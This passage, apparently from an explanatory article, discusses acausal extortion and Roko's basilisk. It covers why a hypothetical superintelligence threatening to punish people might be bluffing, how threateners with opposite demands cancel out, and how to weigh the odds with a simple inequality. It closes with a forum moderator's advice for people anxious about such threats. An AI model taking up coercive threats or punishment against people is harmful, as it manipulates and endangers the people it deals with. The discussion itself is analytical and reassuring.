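*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. If an AI can read a human perfectly but she can't read the AI, it will see any commitment she makes, but she can't see any commitment it makes. She is then like the driver in Chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. If the argument is right, a human target benefits from being unable to read the AI. The essay presents this argument cautiously, since it finds no obvious solution even when both sides can read each other's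 code. A person's resolve can also fail, and a threatener that reads her perfectly would know in advance if hers would. It would still have no reason to punish her, though, unless she could distinguish it from a bluffer.

None of this protects people from an irrational threatener. A stupid, violent gunman may shoot someone for defying him even though he gains nothing by it, and a powerful agent might punish refusals out of spite or because it had misjudged its targets. But such an agent would not be responding to an incentive that people had created by thinking about it, so understanding the idea creates no special danger.

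### Threateners that want opposite things

A target also has to know what the threatener wants, because if two threateners with opposite demands are equally likely, she has no reason to obey either. One person who feared acausal threats argued that the demand might be almost anything, because small acts can have large consequences. One alien might want her to order chocolate ice cream, if that would eventually lead humans to build an AI slightly closer to its values, and another might want her to order vanilla.

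Demands can also conflict when the threateners all want the same kind of thing. Suppose one superintelligence will exist if people develop AI quickly, and a different one if they develop it slowly. Both want to exist, so one wants people to hurry and the other wants them to wait, and helping either harms the other. The possible superintelligences may differ from one another as much as they differ from us. Some might care about human welfare, and some might punish people for giving in to threats, to discourage other threateners. People who try to please "the" future superintelligence treat all of these as a single agent.

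The usual reply is that these possibilities aren't equally likely. An AI that wants to exist is more plausible than one that punishes people for helping other AIs. Roko's version is also by far the best known, which could make it a Schelling point for threateners and their targets. Slightly different versions of a superintelligence might also regard themselves as much the same being, in which case they would share an interest instead of competing.

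The reply is partly right. Let *q*₁ be the chance that something will punish the target for refusing a demand, and *q*₂ the chance that something will punish her equally for complying. If complying costs her *D* and the punishment would cost her *H*, she should comply only if

(*q*₁ − *q*₂) · *H* > *D*

With Alice's costs of 10 and 100, *q*₁ would have to exceed *q*₂ by more than ten percentage points. With a punishment of 1,000,000, a difference of just over one in 100,000 would be enough. When the imagined punishment is enormous, the argument from opposing threateners therefore works only if *q*₁ and *q*₂ are almost equal, and there is no good reason to expect that.

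There is also no good reason to trust an estimate of which side is heavier. People can predict that Stockfish gives more weight to its queen than to a pawn because they know the rules of chess completely and have seen a great many games, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how superintelligences would deal with one another. The fame of Roko's version reflects what people on a few websites have discussed, and it probably has very little effect on which AI systems eventually exist. It could still matter because a threatener can influence only people who have guessed what it wants.

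Even so, an easily guessed demand can still be a bluff. A superintelligence that would like people to have hurried its creation would not necessarily use any resources to punish those who didn't. Only systems with some reason to follow through belong in *q*₁ or *q*₂, so putting into *q*₁ every AI that might want to exist ignores the bluffing objection.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an auction in which many threateners compete over one target, each raising its threat above the others. The target couldn't satisfy all of them, so some might carry out their threats. But the essay tentatively concludes that such an auction would not work well, because as the number of threateners grows, giving in becomes worse for the target and refusing them all becomes more attractive.

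### People who are distressed by the idea

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, by a LessWrong moderator, reports that about once a month the forum gets a new user who is frightened of Roko's basilisk or some other acausal threat. Typically the person posts about the fear, other users explain why such threats don't work, and the person replies with a special case the explanation didn't cover. The moderator has found that no amount of explanation really satisfies people in this state. They keep looking for more to read because they are still afraid that they have misunderstood something and are in danger.

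A commenter on the post had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and had spent several days reading about it, hoping to confront the fear. The commenter mainly worried about having already thought about possible threateners in too much detail. The post offers Critch's proposal about short arguments partly as reassurance, but the proposal had made the idea somewhat more frightening to the commenter.

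The bluffing objection addresses this worry, which depends on whether a person has worked out, in technical detail, how a specific mind decides and can tell it apart from one that bluffs. People don't gain that knowledge by being afraid for months, or by reading forum posts or a philosophical account of the subject.

The moderator doubts that more arguments are the answer, though, and thinks many of these people are in a loop of anxiety that worrying sustains. The moderator argues that if thinking about acausal threats is dangerous, it is better to stop, and if it is harmless, the worry is wasted. The moderator acknowledges that "try not to think about it" is hard advice to follow, and suggests finding something else interesting to think about so that the loop can wind down. Another commenter objects that telling people to move on isn't an argument and might offend those who feel nobody takes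 them seriously.

Most of the practical advice would suit any persistent anxiety. The moderator recommends enough sleep, regular meals, time with friends and some exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle. Talking to a friend in person or by video is likely to help more than exchanging text online. The moderator also recommends seeing a therapist, or trying a self-help book on cognitive behavioral therapy if finding one is too hard, and advises people with intrusive, persistent thoughts about the subject to ask a psychiatrist whether they have symptoms of anxiety or depression that need treatment. The moderator guesses that this applies to more than 30% of those who have been anxious about it for over a month.

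The moderator offers these as first guesses, having never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and so doesn't know what usually works. But the moderator knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, aren't worried about acausal extortion, and spend most of their time on work, friends and hobbies.
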